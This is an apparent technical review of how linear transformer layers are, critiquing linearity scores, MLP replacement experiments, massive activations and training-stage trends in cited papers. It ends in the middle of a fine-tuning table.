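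In real networks, the updates grow along with the hidden states. In GPT-2 XL, the hidden states grow by about 4.5% per layer over most of the depth and the updates grow at a similar rate, so a longer hidden state doesn't necessarily mean that each layer contributes a smaller share of it. Still, the hidden state's length can limit a layer's effect. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* proposes a design in which each layer changes the hidden state's direction while a separate channel tracks its length. This made the layers' contributions more even across depth and improved the training loss, most of all in the deepest models. If that result holds up, some of the small updates in ordinary transformers reflect a limitation of the design, and the layers would contribute more under a different one.

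### Subtracting the input correctly

The formula that Mussabayev and Mussabayev print for their "centered" score gives the same result as the ordinary score because it does not rescale the difference. It also normalises *X* and *Y* separately before subtracting, which can hide a layer's contribution. If a layer doubled every hidden state, *X* and *Y* would be identical after normalisation and their difference would be zero, even though the layer had added a full copy of its input.

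The code may well compute the score correctly despite the error in the printed formula. Mussabayev and Mussabayev built their package on the one that Razzhigaev and colleagues released. The README of that earlier package describes the function for the centred score as "the same as linearity between X and Y - X", and applying the ordinary score to those two arguments rescales the difference, as it should. If the multimodal study called this function unchanged, its plots show update linearity and only the printed formula is wrong.

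Even then, the plots can't support Mussabayev and Mussabayev's conclusion that the centred scores reveal a "surprisingly low contribution" of each layer to the residual stream. Update linearity doesn't measure the size of a layer's update, and the ordinary score indicates that size only if update linearity is also known. If the two scores were nearly equal and both below 1, the relation would put the update share near 1, which is a large contribution. For the text tokens, both scores are 1 by construction, so the ratio that would give the share is zero divided by zero.

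The README's example shows that the centred score can also mislead in the other direction. It generates two unrelated sets of 1,000 random vectors with 10 coordinates each. The expected linearity score is about 0.01, which is appropriate for unrelated sets, but the centred score is about 0.5. This is because the difference *Y* − *X* contains −*X*, which makes up half of its variance and which a linear map predicts perfectly from *X*. In terms of the relation, the update share is 2, so the unexplained fraction is 0.99 divided by 2, or about 0.5. High update linearity can therefore come from a "layer" that erases its input and writes something unpredictable in its place. A share above 1 is a warning sign of this, so the share should be reported with both scores.

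### Whipp's measurements of the MLP alone

Recording an MLP sublayer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream separates the MLP's contribution from the part the skip connection copies. Whipp, an independent researcher, did this in a June 2026 preprint for all twelve MLPs in each of three small models: GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. All three have hidden states of 768 numbers. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m use the GELU activation function, while llama-160m has a gated MLP, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input together.

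Whipp ran about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) through the frozen model and recorded the normalised vector entering each MLP and the vector leaving it. For each MLP, he solved exactly for the best affine map using 80% of the tokens and scored it on the held-out 20%. With about 12,000 fitting tokens for 768 coordinates, imprecision in the matrix should inflate the unexplained share by only about 7% of its value, so the sample-size problem affects these scores much less than those of the multimodal study.

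| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These scores for MLP sublayers leave out attention and normalisation, so they can't be used as update linearity in the relation above. But the table does show that layers with very high linearity scores can contain strongly nonlinear parts. If attention in GPT-2's ninth layer added nothing, and the MLP's output were as hard to predict linearly from the layer's input as from the MLP's own input, the layer would still score 0.99 with an update 11% as long as its output.

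Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural". The comparison between GPT-2 and Pythia-160m only partly supports this, because their architectures also differ. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel and encodes positions differently. The variation within each model is better evidence. GPT-2's twelve MLPs all have the same design, so the differences in their scores must come from their learned weights and the inputs they receive.

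The overall profile is stable across texts, but individual values are less certain. Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and the profiles correlated with the Wikipedia ones at 0.95 to 0.99. Scores shifted by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, and by about 0.20 in the worst case. However, the eleventh MLP in GPT-2 scores 0.67 in the survey, 0.74 in a run with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 in a cross-validation that reports a spread of only 0.06 between folds. Errors of this size would not erase the contrast between the third and the ninth MLP, but they might erase the partial recovery at the end of GPT-2.

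For GPT-2's second MLP, the exact fit reached 0.95 and the trained fit only 0.25 because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Their variance in the strongest direction is about 30 million times that in the weakest. Gradient training learns quickly along strong directions and very slowly along weak ones, so a linear layer needed around 50,000 steps to converge instead of 3,000.

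Two different kinds of MLP can also get a high score. Whipp measured the effective rank of each map, meaning the smallest number of directions a fitted map needs to reach 90% of the full score. GPT-2's third MLP scores 0.996 but has an effective rank of 1, and the median R² of its individual output coordinates is 0.16. Its score is high because one output direction has enormous variance and is almost perfectly linear. Pythia's first MLP has a lower score, 0.92, but is more linear in the ordinary sense, since its effective rank is 376 and its median R² is 0.89.

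Whipp then tested whether the linear map misses products of pairs of input features, the simplest thing a linear map can't compute. He froze the exact linear map, added 16 product terms, each multiplying one weighted sum of the inputs by another, and trained only those. The median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. Across the 36 MLPs, the gain had almost no correlation (0.004) with the amount left to explain. This suggests that a few simple products don't account for what the linear map misses, even in llama-160m, whose MLPs multiply by design. It doesn't rule out a large number of products, or products of more than two features. On the two llama-160m MLPs where Whipp compared them, a small two-layer network with its own GELU did only slightly better than the product terms.

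In a check on a larger model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, two MLPs had linear scores of only 0.04 to 0.07. Whipp treats this result as directional, and sample size is one reason to agree. TinyLlama has 2,048 coordinates, so fitting on 12,000 to 24,000 tokens would make the held-out score roughly 0.1 too low. These MLPs would still be far from linear after correcting for this.

### Why a good fit can still damage the model

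Whipp also put the fitted maps into the running models, one at a time, and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The increases in perplexity don't track how well the maps fit. The first MLP in llama-160m scores 0.96, yet replacing it raises perplexity by 76 points, from about 41 to about 117. The second scores 0.47, and replacing it raises perplexity by 19 points. The same mismatch appears between models. Pythia's MLPs are more linear than GPT-2's on average (0.79 against 0.57), but replacing those in its first three layers raises perplexity by 52, 63 and 56 points, while replacing the first two in GPT-2 raises it by 2.6 and 1.1.

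Whipp attributes the damage to later layers' sensitivity to small early errors. The size of the update could also explain it, and his figures don't rule this out, because a score for the MLP's output doesn't measure how large that output is compared with the stream. Missing 4% of an output that makes up nearly all of the stream leaves an error of 0.04, while missing 53% of an output with a share of 0.04 leaves an error of only 0.02. First layers tend to contribute a lot, since the stream they write into holds little besides the token's embedding. Low-variance coordinates may also matter. The fourth MLP in llama-160m scores 0.98, yet the damage is 40 points, and Whipp lists it among the MLPs whose score depends on a few dominant directions.

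The results with product terms suggest the same thing. In llama-160m's first MLP, adding these terms raised R² by only 0.002 but reduced the degradation in the model's predictions from 76 points to 43, so they recovered something that accounts for very little variance but matters to the predictions.

Yoo replaced a whole layer's output, rather than an MLP's, with the prediction of his local maps, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed at each token. Tokens with larger errors mostly showed larger changes, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. His errors are relative to the whole next hidden state, so they already take the size of the update into account. But larger errors of any kind should do more harm, so showing that the unpredicted part is special would require comparing it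 with random errors of the same length.

Independent measurements also show that Pythia is harder to linearise than GPT-2. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted linear maps to single MLPs in six models, using 10,000 tokens and a very light ridge penalty. In GPT-2 Large, replacing one MLP with its linear map raised perplexity by 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-160M, the increase ranged from 8.6% to 118% over five tested layers and was largest at the third layer. In Pythia-2.8B, it ranged from 1.9% to 513% and was largest at the first layer. Pythia-2.8B is the widest of the models, and 10,000 tokens is a small sample for fitting a map over its 2,560 coordinates, so part of its perplexity increase may come from an imprecisely estimated matrix.

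Balogh infers that most MLP computation is nearly linear because replacing an MLP with a linear map usually degrades the model only slightly. Whipp's table makes that inference doubtful. The middle MLPs of GPT-2 small are only 22 to 40% linear. If those of GPT-2 Medium are similar, they are far from linear, yet replacing any one of them degrades the model by under 3.5% in most of the middle layers. An MLP that contributes little could be replaced with anything, or deleted, with little effect. Comparing the degradation from deleting the MLP with the degradation from replacing it with a linear map shows how much the map contributes.

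## Finding the tokens and coordinates that the average score hides

Update linearity and the update share still pool all tokens and coordinates, so a few extreme values can determine the result. Many current language models carry such values through most of their layers.

### How much each coordinate and each token counts

The linearity score weights each coordinate's R² by its variance. With *Y* again for the centred hidden states after the layer:

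$$\text{score}=\sum_j w_j R_j^2,\qquad w_j=\frac{\lVert Y_{\cdot j}\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

One can also split the same score by token. With *yᵢ* for token *i*'s centred hidden state and *eᵢ* for its error:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i v_i\left(1-\frac{\lVert e_i\rVert^2}{\lVert y_i\rVert^2}\right),\qquad v_i=\frac{\lVert y_i\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

A token therefore counts in proportion to its squared distance from the average hidden state.

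Suppose one of 768 coordinates holds 99% of the variance and the layer copies it exactly, while no linear map can predict anything about the other 767. The copied coordinate contributes 0.99 × 1 to the score and the rest contribute 0.01 × 0, so the layer scores 0.99.

Looking at the update separately helps only partly. Suppose the layer overwrites each of the 767 coordinates with a fresh random value of the same variance. Update linearity is then 0.5, for the same reason as with the README's unrelated vectors. For those vectors the update share was 2, which was a warning sign, but here it is only 0.02. Although the layer has replaced nearly the whole hidden state, such a low share suggests that it does very little.

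A single token can have the same effect. In a text of 1,000 tokens, suppose the first token lies 100 times as far from the average as each of the others. Its squared distance is 10,000, compared with 999 for the others combined, so it accounts for 91% of the variance. If a matrix reproduces this token exactly and the layer scores 0.99, the remaining tokens score only 0.89. If the first token lies 1,000 times as far out, reproducing it is enough for a score of 0.999, even if the matrix captures none of the variance in the other tokens.

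The result also depends on the length of the pieces into which the calibration text is cut. Using pieces of 100 tokens instead of 1,000 gives ten times as many first tokens, and in the milder case raises their share of the variance from 91% to 99%. The same layer could look more linear just because the pieces are shorter.

### Massive activations and outlier coordinates

Such distances are realistic. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a layer that amplifies the first token to hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a milder effect in GPT-2 models, where the first token's length is close to ten times that of the others.

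The extra length comes from massive activations, very large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. The largest early values they found were about −300 in Llama 3.1 8B, −450 in GPT-2, −1,211 in Llama 2 13B and −9,057 in Qwen2.5-7B, all on the first token. An outlier coordinate, by contrast, takes unusually large values on many tokens.

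Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations appear and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write them into the residual stream, the skip connection carries them forward, and one or a few late sublayers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP of the seventh layer writes them and the last two of the 36 layers remove them. The layers in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already in these coordinates. The middle layers are therefore close to the worked example, in that a few coordinates hold much of the variance and pass through almost unchanged.

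The sublayer that writes the values is strongly nonlinear. In Llama 2 7B, as Sun and colleagues show, the MLP's output in an affected coordinate is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where *h̃* is the normalised hidden state, *s* is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Only tokens that point along *s* get a massive value. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that the trigger can be a single coordinate of the MLP's input, always the same one in a given model.

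A linear map may still fit this step well. Many models put the same special token at the start of every text. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start token has the same hidden state in every text, and the matrix only has to map that one input correctly. This is easy if some linear function of the hidden state separates the start token from all others. GPT-2's third MLP may be an example. It scored 0.996 in Whipp's survey, and a single direction accounted for nearly all of that score, but Whipp did not trace where the direction comes from.

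Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that if the first token's squared length is *c* times the combined squared length of all other tokens, at least *c*/(*c* + 1) of the total squared length (without centring) lies along one direction. They measured first-token lengths that jump by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in models including Pythia, Llama 3 and BLOOM, and they note that the concentrated layers coincide with the near-linear ones. When they stopped the first MLP of Llama 3 8B from writing to the start token, the variance stayed spread over more directions. They did not measure linearity with and without this intervention, which would show how much of the score the start token accounts for.

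Estimates of how much variance the extremes hold differ widely. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, examined eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average (1 to 17% depending on the model), and the top five held about 19%. The 99% in the worked example is extreme by comparison, but each measure is a single figure per model, and the same study finds the variance more concentrated in the middle layers than near the output. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with large activations in their middle layers, just one or two directions cover 50 to 90% of the variance there.

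The choice of tokens probably explains some of the disagreement. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a huge hidden state at the first token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* recorded the hidden states of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama puts a special start token before the text, so its massive values would fall outside this sample. Qwen2.5 doesn't add a start token by default, so its massive values can fall on an ordinary word.

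Massive activations probably don't fully explain the linearity score of 0.99. Sun and colleagues find them only in intermediate layers, while the scores that Razzhigaev and colleagues report stay close to 1 from the first layers to the last. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't give scores for individual coordinates or mention leaving out the first token, so it is unknown how much massive activations raise the scores in the intermediate layers.

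### Checking coordinates and tokens separately

The simplest check is to compute R² for each output coordinate and report the median next to the pooled score. In the worked example the median is 0. A related check is to divide each output coordinate by its standard deviation before scoring. This weights all coordinates equally, so the score becomes the average of their R² values, which is 1/768 ≈ 0.001 in the example. In ordinary least squares this requires no new fit, since the best prediction of one coordinate doesn't depend on the scale of the others. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) proposed the same standardisation for cosine similarity after finding that a few high-variance coordinates dominated it.

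Both checks depend on the choice of axes, whereas the pooled score doesn't. If one rotated the hidden states so that the dominant direction had an equal share in all 768 coordinates, each coordinate would get about 99% of its variance from that direction. Every R² would be about 0.99, and the median would be uninformative. The checks work for massive activations because these occur in a few specific coordinates. If a dominant direction is spread over many coordinates, one can instead compute R² along the principal components of *Y*, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. The weakest components may contain little but rounding error, so a low R² for them isn't necessarily a sign of nonlinearity.

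To remove the first token, one should drop its row from *X* and *Y* and recompute the averages, but leave the token in the text that the model reads. Deleting it from the text would change the other hidden states, because later tokens attend to it heavily, and would put another token at the start. Massive activations can also occur on punctuation marks and other delimiters, so excluding all tokens whose hidden-state vectors exceed some length is safer than relying on position.

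Removing tokens does not deal with outlier coordinates. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) trained a standard transformer with 290 million parameters in which the largest coordinate was, on average, 28 times as large as the median one. That coordinate's magnitude on the start token was almost exactly its average over all tokens, so leaving out the start token would have changed little. Clipping handles both outlier tokens and outlier coordinates. Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the five highest-variance coordinates to within three standard deviations of the mean, and their ranking of the eight models by how widely variance is spread did not change.

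None of these weightings measures what matters for the model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* finds that the high-variance directions are not the computationally important ones. But massive activations can be essential. When Raman and colleagues set them to zero in the MLP's output, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 5.6 to over a million, while that of GPT-2 rose only from 14.8 to 14.9. Zeroing the massive values one step earlier, before the MLP's last matrix, raised Llama's perplexity only to 6.2. Yet Raman and colleagues say that this also keeps massive values out of the output. Until someone explains that difference, a linear replacement for a layer should reproduce the massive values, even if the score leaves them out.

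The natural measure for a single token is its relative error ‖eᵢ‖²/‖yᵢ‖², reported across tokens as the median and the worst few percent. If all tokens are equally far from the average, a score of 0.99 can mean that every token has a relative error of 1%, or that one token in 100 has a relative error of 100% and the rest have none.

### The long tail of errors in OPT-1.3B

In real layers, the error can be spread unevenly across tokens. Razzhigaev and colleagues plotted the length of each token's error in several layers of OPT-1.3B, and in some of them the distribution has a long tail, with a few tokens having much larger errors than the rest. They call these "sparse spikes of non-linearity". They propose a "feature triggering regime", in which rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing that has a large influence on the model's behaviour.

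They did not test this hypothesis. As support, they cite work in which a model runs with only a small subset of its parameters, chosen for each input, but that work concerns parameters, not tokens. The tail could also have other causes. The plotted errors are absolute lengths, so a token whose vector is 100 times as long as the others, with a relative error of 1%, has the same plotted error as an ordinary token with a relative error of 100%. A large error can also result from missing context rather than nonlinearity.

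Testing the hypothesis requires an intervention, such as replacing a layer with its linear map, restoring the layer's true output for the 1% of tokens with the largest relative errors, and measuring how much of the lost prediction quality returns. If the hypothesis is right, this should help more than removing the same amount of error from randomly chosen tokens. Yoo's replacement experiment lacks this comparison, so it can't settle the question.

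### Linearity and context in LLM-Microscope

*LLM-Microscope* looks at which tokens have the large errors. With *A* for the fitted matrix, Razzhigaev and colleagues define a token's nonlinearity as the length of its error:

$$E_i=\lVert A h_i-h'_i\rVert$$

They then average this over the layers and compare it with a measure of how much of the preceding text a token's hidden states contain. To get the second measure, they combine the token's states from all layers into one vector, pass it through a small network, and train a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. The token's score is the reconstruction loss

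$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

where *eᵢ* is now that combined vector. A low loss means that the token carries a lot of context. On Wikipedia text, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest losses and nouns were among the highest.

Across 13 models, tokens with a lower reconstruction loss tended to have smaller linear errors. It would have been reasonable to expect roughly the opposite, since a matrix applied to one token at a time should do worst on tokens that receive the most information from others. Perhaps the low-loss tokens receive their context in a few early layers and then change little, which would keep their average error low, but the study doesn't test this.

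| Model | Correlation between error and reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.561 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.515 |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.482 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.410 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.406 |
| OPT-2.7b | 0.401 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.367 |
| OPT-13b | 0.359 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.328 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.199 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.152 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.050 |

The abstract calls the correlation strong, as does the abstract of the conference version, *When a Comma Holds More Context Than a Noun* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025). The square of a correlation is the share of variance that the two quantities have in common, which is 31% for Gemma-2-9b, 13% for the median model and 0.25% for Llama-3 8B. In most of the models, tokens that carry more context have somewhat smaller errors on average, but the correlations are too weak to predict one token's error from its context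 score. In Llama-3 8B there is practically no relationship. All 13 correlations have p-values below 0.05, but with about 1,500 independent tokens even a correlation of 0.05 passes that threshold.

Llama-3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture, yet their correlations are 0.05 and 0.33. Fine-tuning may have changed the relationship, or the reconstruction network may have trained better for one than for the other. Massive activations could also contribute, because the Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme values, and a few first tokens with huge errors can hide a trend among the rest. But they can't be the full explanation, since Llama 3.2 3B also has massive activations and has a correlation of 0.37. A rank correlation would help to settle this, because it ignores how extreme the values are.

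Differences in vector length could produce the whole correlation. *E* is an absolute length, so if the map misses every token by 10% of its length, a hidden state of length 60 gets an error of 6 and one of length 50 gets an error of 5, although both are equally linear. If nouns had longer vectors than determiners, they would have larger errors and higher reconstruction losses, and the two measures would correlate without any link between linearity and context. The printed formula may make this worse. It fits *A* to centred matrices, each divided by its own norm, but appears to apply it to the original hidden states. If the formula is taken literally, this adds an error of about 4% of each token's length in a layer where hidden states grow by 4.5%.

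It is unclear whether nouns have longer vectors in these models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) cites an earlier finding, from BERT, that extreme coordinates take larger values on more frequent tokens, though less so in later layers. This pattern and massive activations on punctuation would both make the vectors of determiners and punctuation longer and their errors larger, which would weaken the reported correlation or even reverse it. Differences in length could therefore be hiding a stronger relationship or creating a false one. Dividing each error by the length of the token's centred hidden state would remove the direct effect of length. Dividing by the length of the token's update instead would show whether context-rich tokens have more linear updates or only smaller ones.

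Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted common function words from the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell from 0.430 to 0.365. This is evidence that these words, which have high context scores and, on average, small linear errors, matter to the model's performance. The feature triggering hypothesis concerns the tokens with the largest errors, and the researchers did not delete those for comparison.

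## Tracking layer linearity through pretraining and fine-tuning

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that linearity falls during pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, and rises during fine-tuning, the shorter phase in which it learns a particular task. These results use two different scores, one that includes the copied input for pretraining and one that leaves it out for fine-tuning, so they don't show a single property reversing direction.

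### Comparing checkpoints on equal terms

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights from some point in training. Checkpoints of one model are easier to compare than different models because they have the same width and split text into tokens the same way. If every checkpoint is also run on the same documents, cut at the same places, the baseline for unrelated data is always *d*/(*n* − 1) and can't create a trend. One should fit a new matrix at each checkpoint, because an old matrix's error would also reflect later changes in the weights. Each matrix should be scored on documents not used to fit it.

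The first token should be excluded from both the fit and the score. Trained models often produce massive activations there, but there is no reason to expect them in a randomly initialised model. Including the token could therefore make the middle layers look more linear when these activations appear during training.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures how widely variance is spread across directions at public intermediate checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo-2 model families. The spread goes through three phases during pretraining, with a similar pattern across the depth of the network. This affects the linearity score because the score weights each direction by its variance. Suppose a linear map explains all of the variance in one direction and 90% in another. If the first direction holds 90% of the total variance, the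 score is 0.99. If the two directions later hold equal shares, the score falls to 0.95, although the map explains each direction as well as before.

An average over layers doesn't show which layers changed. In a 24-layer network, a fall in the average from 0.99 to 0.98 could mean that every layer lost 0.01 or that a single layer lost 0.24. The results should therefore include the update linearity and update share of each layer.

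### The falling score during pretraining

Razzhigaev and colleagues computed the score at different pretraining steps for open-source models with public checkpoints, and also studied models they had trained themselves on small datasets. They plot the average score over layers and report that it gradually decreases in all the models they examined. In the text, they don't name the models or the steps, and they give the direction of the change but not its size.

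They conclude that "pretraining tends to increase nonlinearity within layers". The curve doesn't establish this, because it shows the ordinary score, which depends on update share as well as on update linearity. With invented but realistic numbers, an early checkpoint could have a score of 0.992 and a later one 0.980 for quite different reasons:

| Checkpoint | Update linearity | Update share | Score |
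|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.992 |
| Later, with less linear updates of the same size | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.980 |
| Later, with larger updates that are equally linear | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.980 |
| Later, with much larger updates that are more linear | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.980 |

Larger updates are a natural explanation, since a layer that has learned something useful may contribute more to the hidden state. In the last row, the score falls even though the updates have become more linear. Nonlinearity alone can also lower the score only so far. With an update share of 0.02, the score can't go below 0.98 even if no matrix can predict any of the update, so a lower score would require larger updates.

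The share may not grow during training, however. In an untrained network, the updates tend to be equally long and to point in unrelated directions. If the embedding is as long as one update, the first layer's update makes up half of the squared length of that layer's output, and the thirty-sixth layer's update makes up 1/37. The early layers would start with large shares that training could reduce. Their size depends on the scale of the initial weights, which differs between models.

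Update linearity probably changes too. ReLU, the activation function in OPT, leaves positive numbers alone and sends negative ones to zero, so it equals half its input plus half the absolute value of its input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$$

ReLU(x) is the sum of a linear term, x/2, and an absolute-value term, |x|/2. For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, no linear map can predict any of the absolute-value term. The linear term accounts for about 73% of the output's variance in an MLP with random weights, so the MLP should have a linear score of about 0.73 before training. With GELU, the score should be at least about 0.70, and it approaches 1 as the weights in the first matrix get smaller.

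Trained MLPs score both above and below these values. In Whipp's survey, eight of the twelve MLPs in GPT-2 score below 0.70, compared with two in Pythia-160m. This suggests that training made most of GPT-2's MLPs less linear than random ones, but not most of Pythia's. The comparison is only approximate, because the inputs in real models aren't normally distributed and attention adds its own contribution. Still, there is little reason to expect update linearity to fall in every model.

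Pythia and OLMo-2 would be good models for checking this, but no one appears to have published a replication of the falling score on their checkpoints. The closest work uses a different measure and finds that "linearity" increases.

### A straighter path through the layers

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, treated a token's hidden states at successive layers as points on a path and measured how straight the path is. They scale each of the *L* updates to length 1, add them up, and divide *L* by the length of the sum:

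$$\text{line-shape score}=\frac{L}{\left\lVert\sum_{l=1}^{L}u_l/\lVert u_l\rVert\right\rVert}$$

The line-shape score is 1 if every layer's update for a token points in the same direction, and higher if the token's path through the layers bends. On 1,200 benchmark prompts, the score averaged 6.54 in randomly initialised models and 4.25 in trained ones. In Pythia 12B, the path also became straighter during training.

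The value at initialisation is roughly what random directions would produce. If the updates are all perpendicular to one another, the score is the square root of *L*, which is 6.6 for a network of 43 layers. At that depth, a score of 4.25 means the average cosine between two updates is only about 0.03, so the trained paths are straighter than random ones but still far from straight.

More importantly, the straightness of a token's path doesn't show whether the layers are linear. If every layer rotated the hidden states by 90 degrees, each layer would be exactly linear, but four of them would return every token to its starting point and the line-shape score would be infinite. If every layer moved each token a random distance along one fixed direction, the paths would be perfectly straight, but no matrix could predict the distances. Scaling the updates to equal length also removes any effect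 of update size. The path could therefore become straighter while the linearity score falls, so the results of Aubry and colleagues neither confirm nor contradict the pretraining curve.

Their main result bears more directly on linearity. For each layer and token, they computed a Jacobian, the matrix describing how a small change in the token's hidden state would change its update. If the update were a linear function of the token's hidden state alone, this matrix would be the same for every token. In trained models, the leading directions of the Jacobians align across tokens and across layers, and the alignment grows across the Pythia training checkpoints. Models with more alignment also do better on benchmarks.

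The comparison across tokens doesn't show that each layer's update becomes more linear with training, because Aubry and colleagues picked pairs of layers at random. The weights of two untrained layers are unrelated, so their Jacobians wouldn't align even if both layers were exactly linear. Comparing a layer with itself on different tokens, at several checkpoints, would be more informative.

The weights of adjacent layers can be less aligned in a more linear network. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) trained a small 16-layer network with skip connections to recognise handwritten digits. For each weight matrix, they found the input direction that the matrix amplifies most. The average cosine between these directions in adjacent layers, ignoring sign, rose from 0.04 to 0.96 during training. Without the activation function, every layer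 is exactly linear and would have a linearity score of 1, but the average cosine after training was only 0.26.

### Why attention heads show the opposite trend

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear relationships between attention heads are almost absent at initialisation and grow during pretraining. It fits matrices by least squares, as Razzhigaev and colleagues do, but to the queries, keys and values of attention heads. A head computes these vectors by multiplying each token's normalised hidden state by three learned matrices. It uses the queries and keys to compute its attention scores, and the values carry the information it passes on. The study tests, for example, how well a linear map can predict one head's key from another head's key for the same token.

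In an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, one head's key explained less than 5% of the variance in another's on average. In the trained model, the median over pairs of heads was 57% (elsewhere the study gives about 50%), and the five best other heads together explained 76% of the variance in a key on average. The fits used about 30,000 tokens of web text. Because each head has only 128 coordinates, a fit to unrelated data would explain less than 1% of the variance using one head and about 2% using five, so sample size can't explain the result.

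The low value at initialisation follows from the dimensions. Let *m* be the width of the hidden state and *k* the width of a head. A key keeps *k* of the *m* dimensions of the hidden state. Another head with independent random weights keeps a different *k*, and on average the share of its variance that lies within the first head's dimensions is

$$\frac{k}{m}$$

provided the hidden state varies equally in all directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 128/4,096, or about 0.03. The study also proves a bound that covers more than the average. For Gaussian inputs and random matrices with *k* ≤ *m*/2, the squared error of the best linear prediction is almost certain to be at least *k*(*m* − *k*)/2, out of a total of about *km*. When *k* is much smaller than *m*, at least about half of the variance is therefore out of reach.

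Two heads in one layer both multiply the same normalised vector by a matrix, so before positional encoding their keys are exactly linear functions of the same input. Predicting the second key from the first fails at initialisation because the first key contains little of the information in that input, not because of any nonlinearity. The prediction improves when the heads start to keep overlapping information.

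The linearity score for a layer doesn't have this obstacle, since the matrix receives the whole hidden state, and setting *k* = *m* in the formula gives 1. Nonlinearity and missing context lower a layer's score, and both can increase during training while the heads become more redundant. An untrained transformer can therefore have a high linearity score for every layer and almost no predictability between heads.

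Heads could become more predictable because their weight matrices come to read the same directions, or because the hidden states come to vary mostly along a few directions, which many heads would pick up even with unrelated weights. If the hidden states varied along only one direction, any two heads that respond to it would predict each other perfectly. The study has evidence for the first explanation. Across OLMo-2 checkpoints, the key matrices within a layer overlap more and more, the query matrices overlap somewhat less, and the value matrices remain almost independent. But values also become easier to predict as one adds heads to the fit, so the concentration of variance may matter too.

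The study also finds that, as training goes on, the best predictor of a head is less often in another layer and more often in the same one, with the switch at around 50,000 to 100,000 steps. This would fit the falling layer score, since it could happen if layers changed the hidden states more. However, the two percentages must add up to 100, so the share of links across layers also falls whenever links within layers grow faster. The high initial share of links across layers isn't informative either, because all the links are extremely weak at initialisation and a head has many more candidates in all the earlier layers than in its own, so the best one will usually be in another layer by chance.

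The study uses this predictability to save memory. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Storing them for only half of the heads and reconstructing the rest with linear maps reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 55.7% to 45.8%. Reconstructing keys did less harm than reconstructing values, which fits the difference in overlap.

### Higher update linearity after fine-tuning

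Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four tasks. Three tasks came from the SuperGLUE benchmark, and the researchers treated each as a binary classification of the text. MultiRC and BoolQ involve answering questions about a passage, and CB involves judging whether a text commits its author to a claim. The fourth task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to score the better of two responses higher. The table shows how much update linearity changed, with a spread that appears to come from repeating the training with different random seeds.

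| Model | BoolQ | Reward modelling | MultiRC | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.217 ± 0.038 | 0.060 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.008 | 0.048 ± 0.009 |
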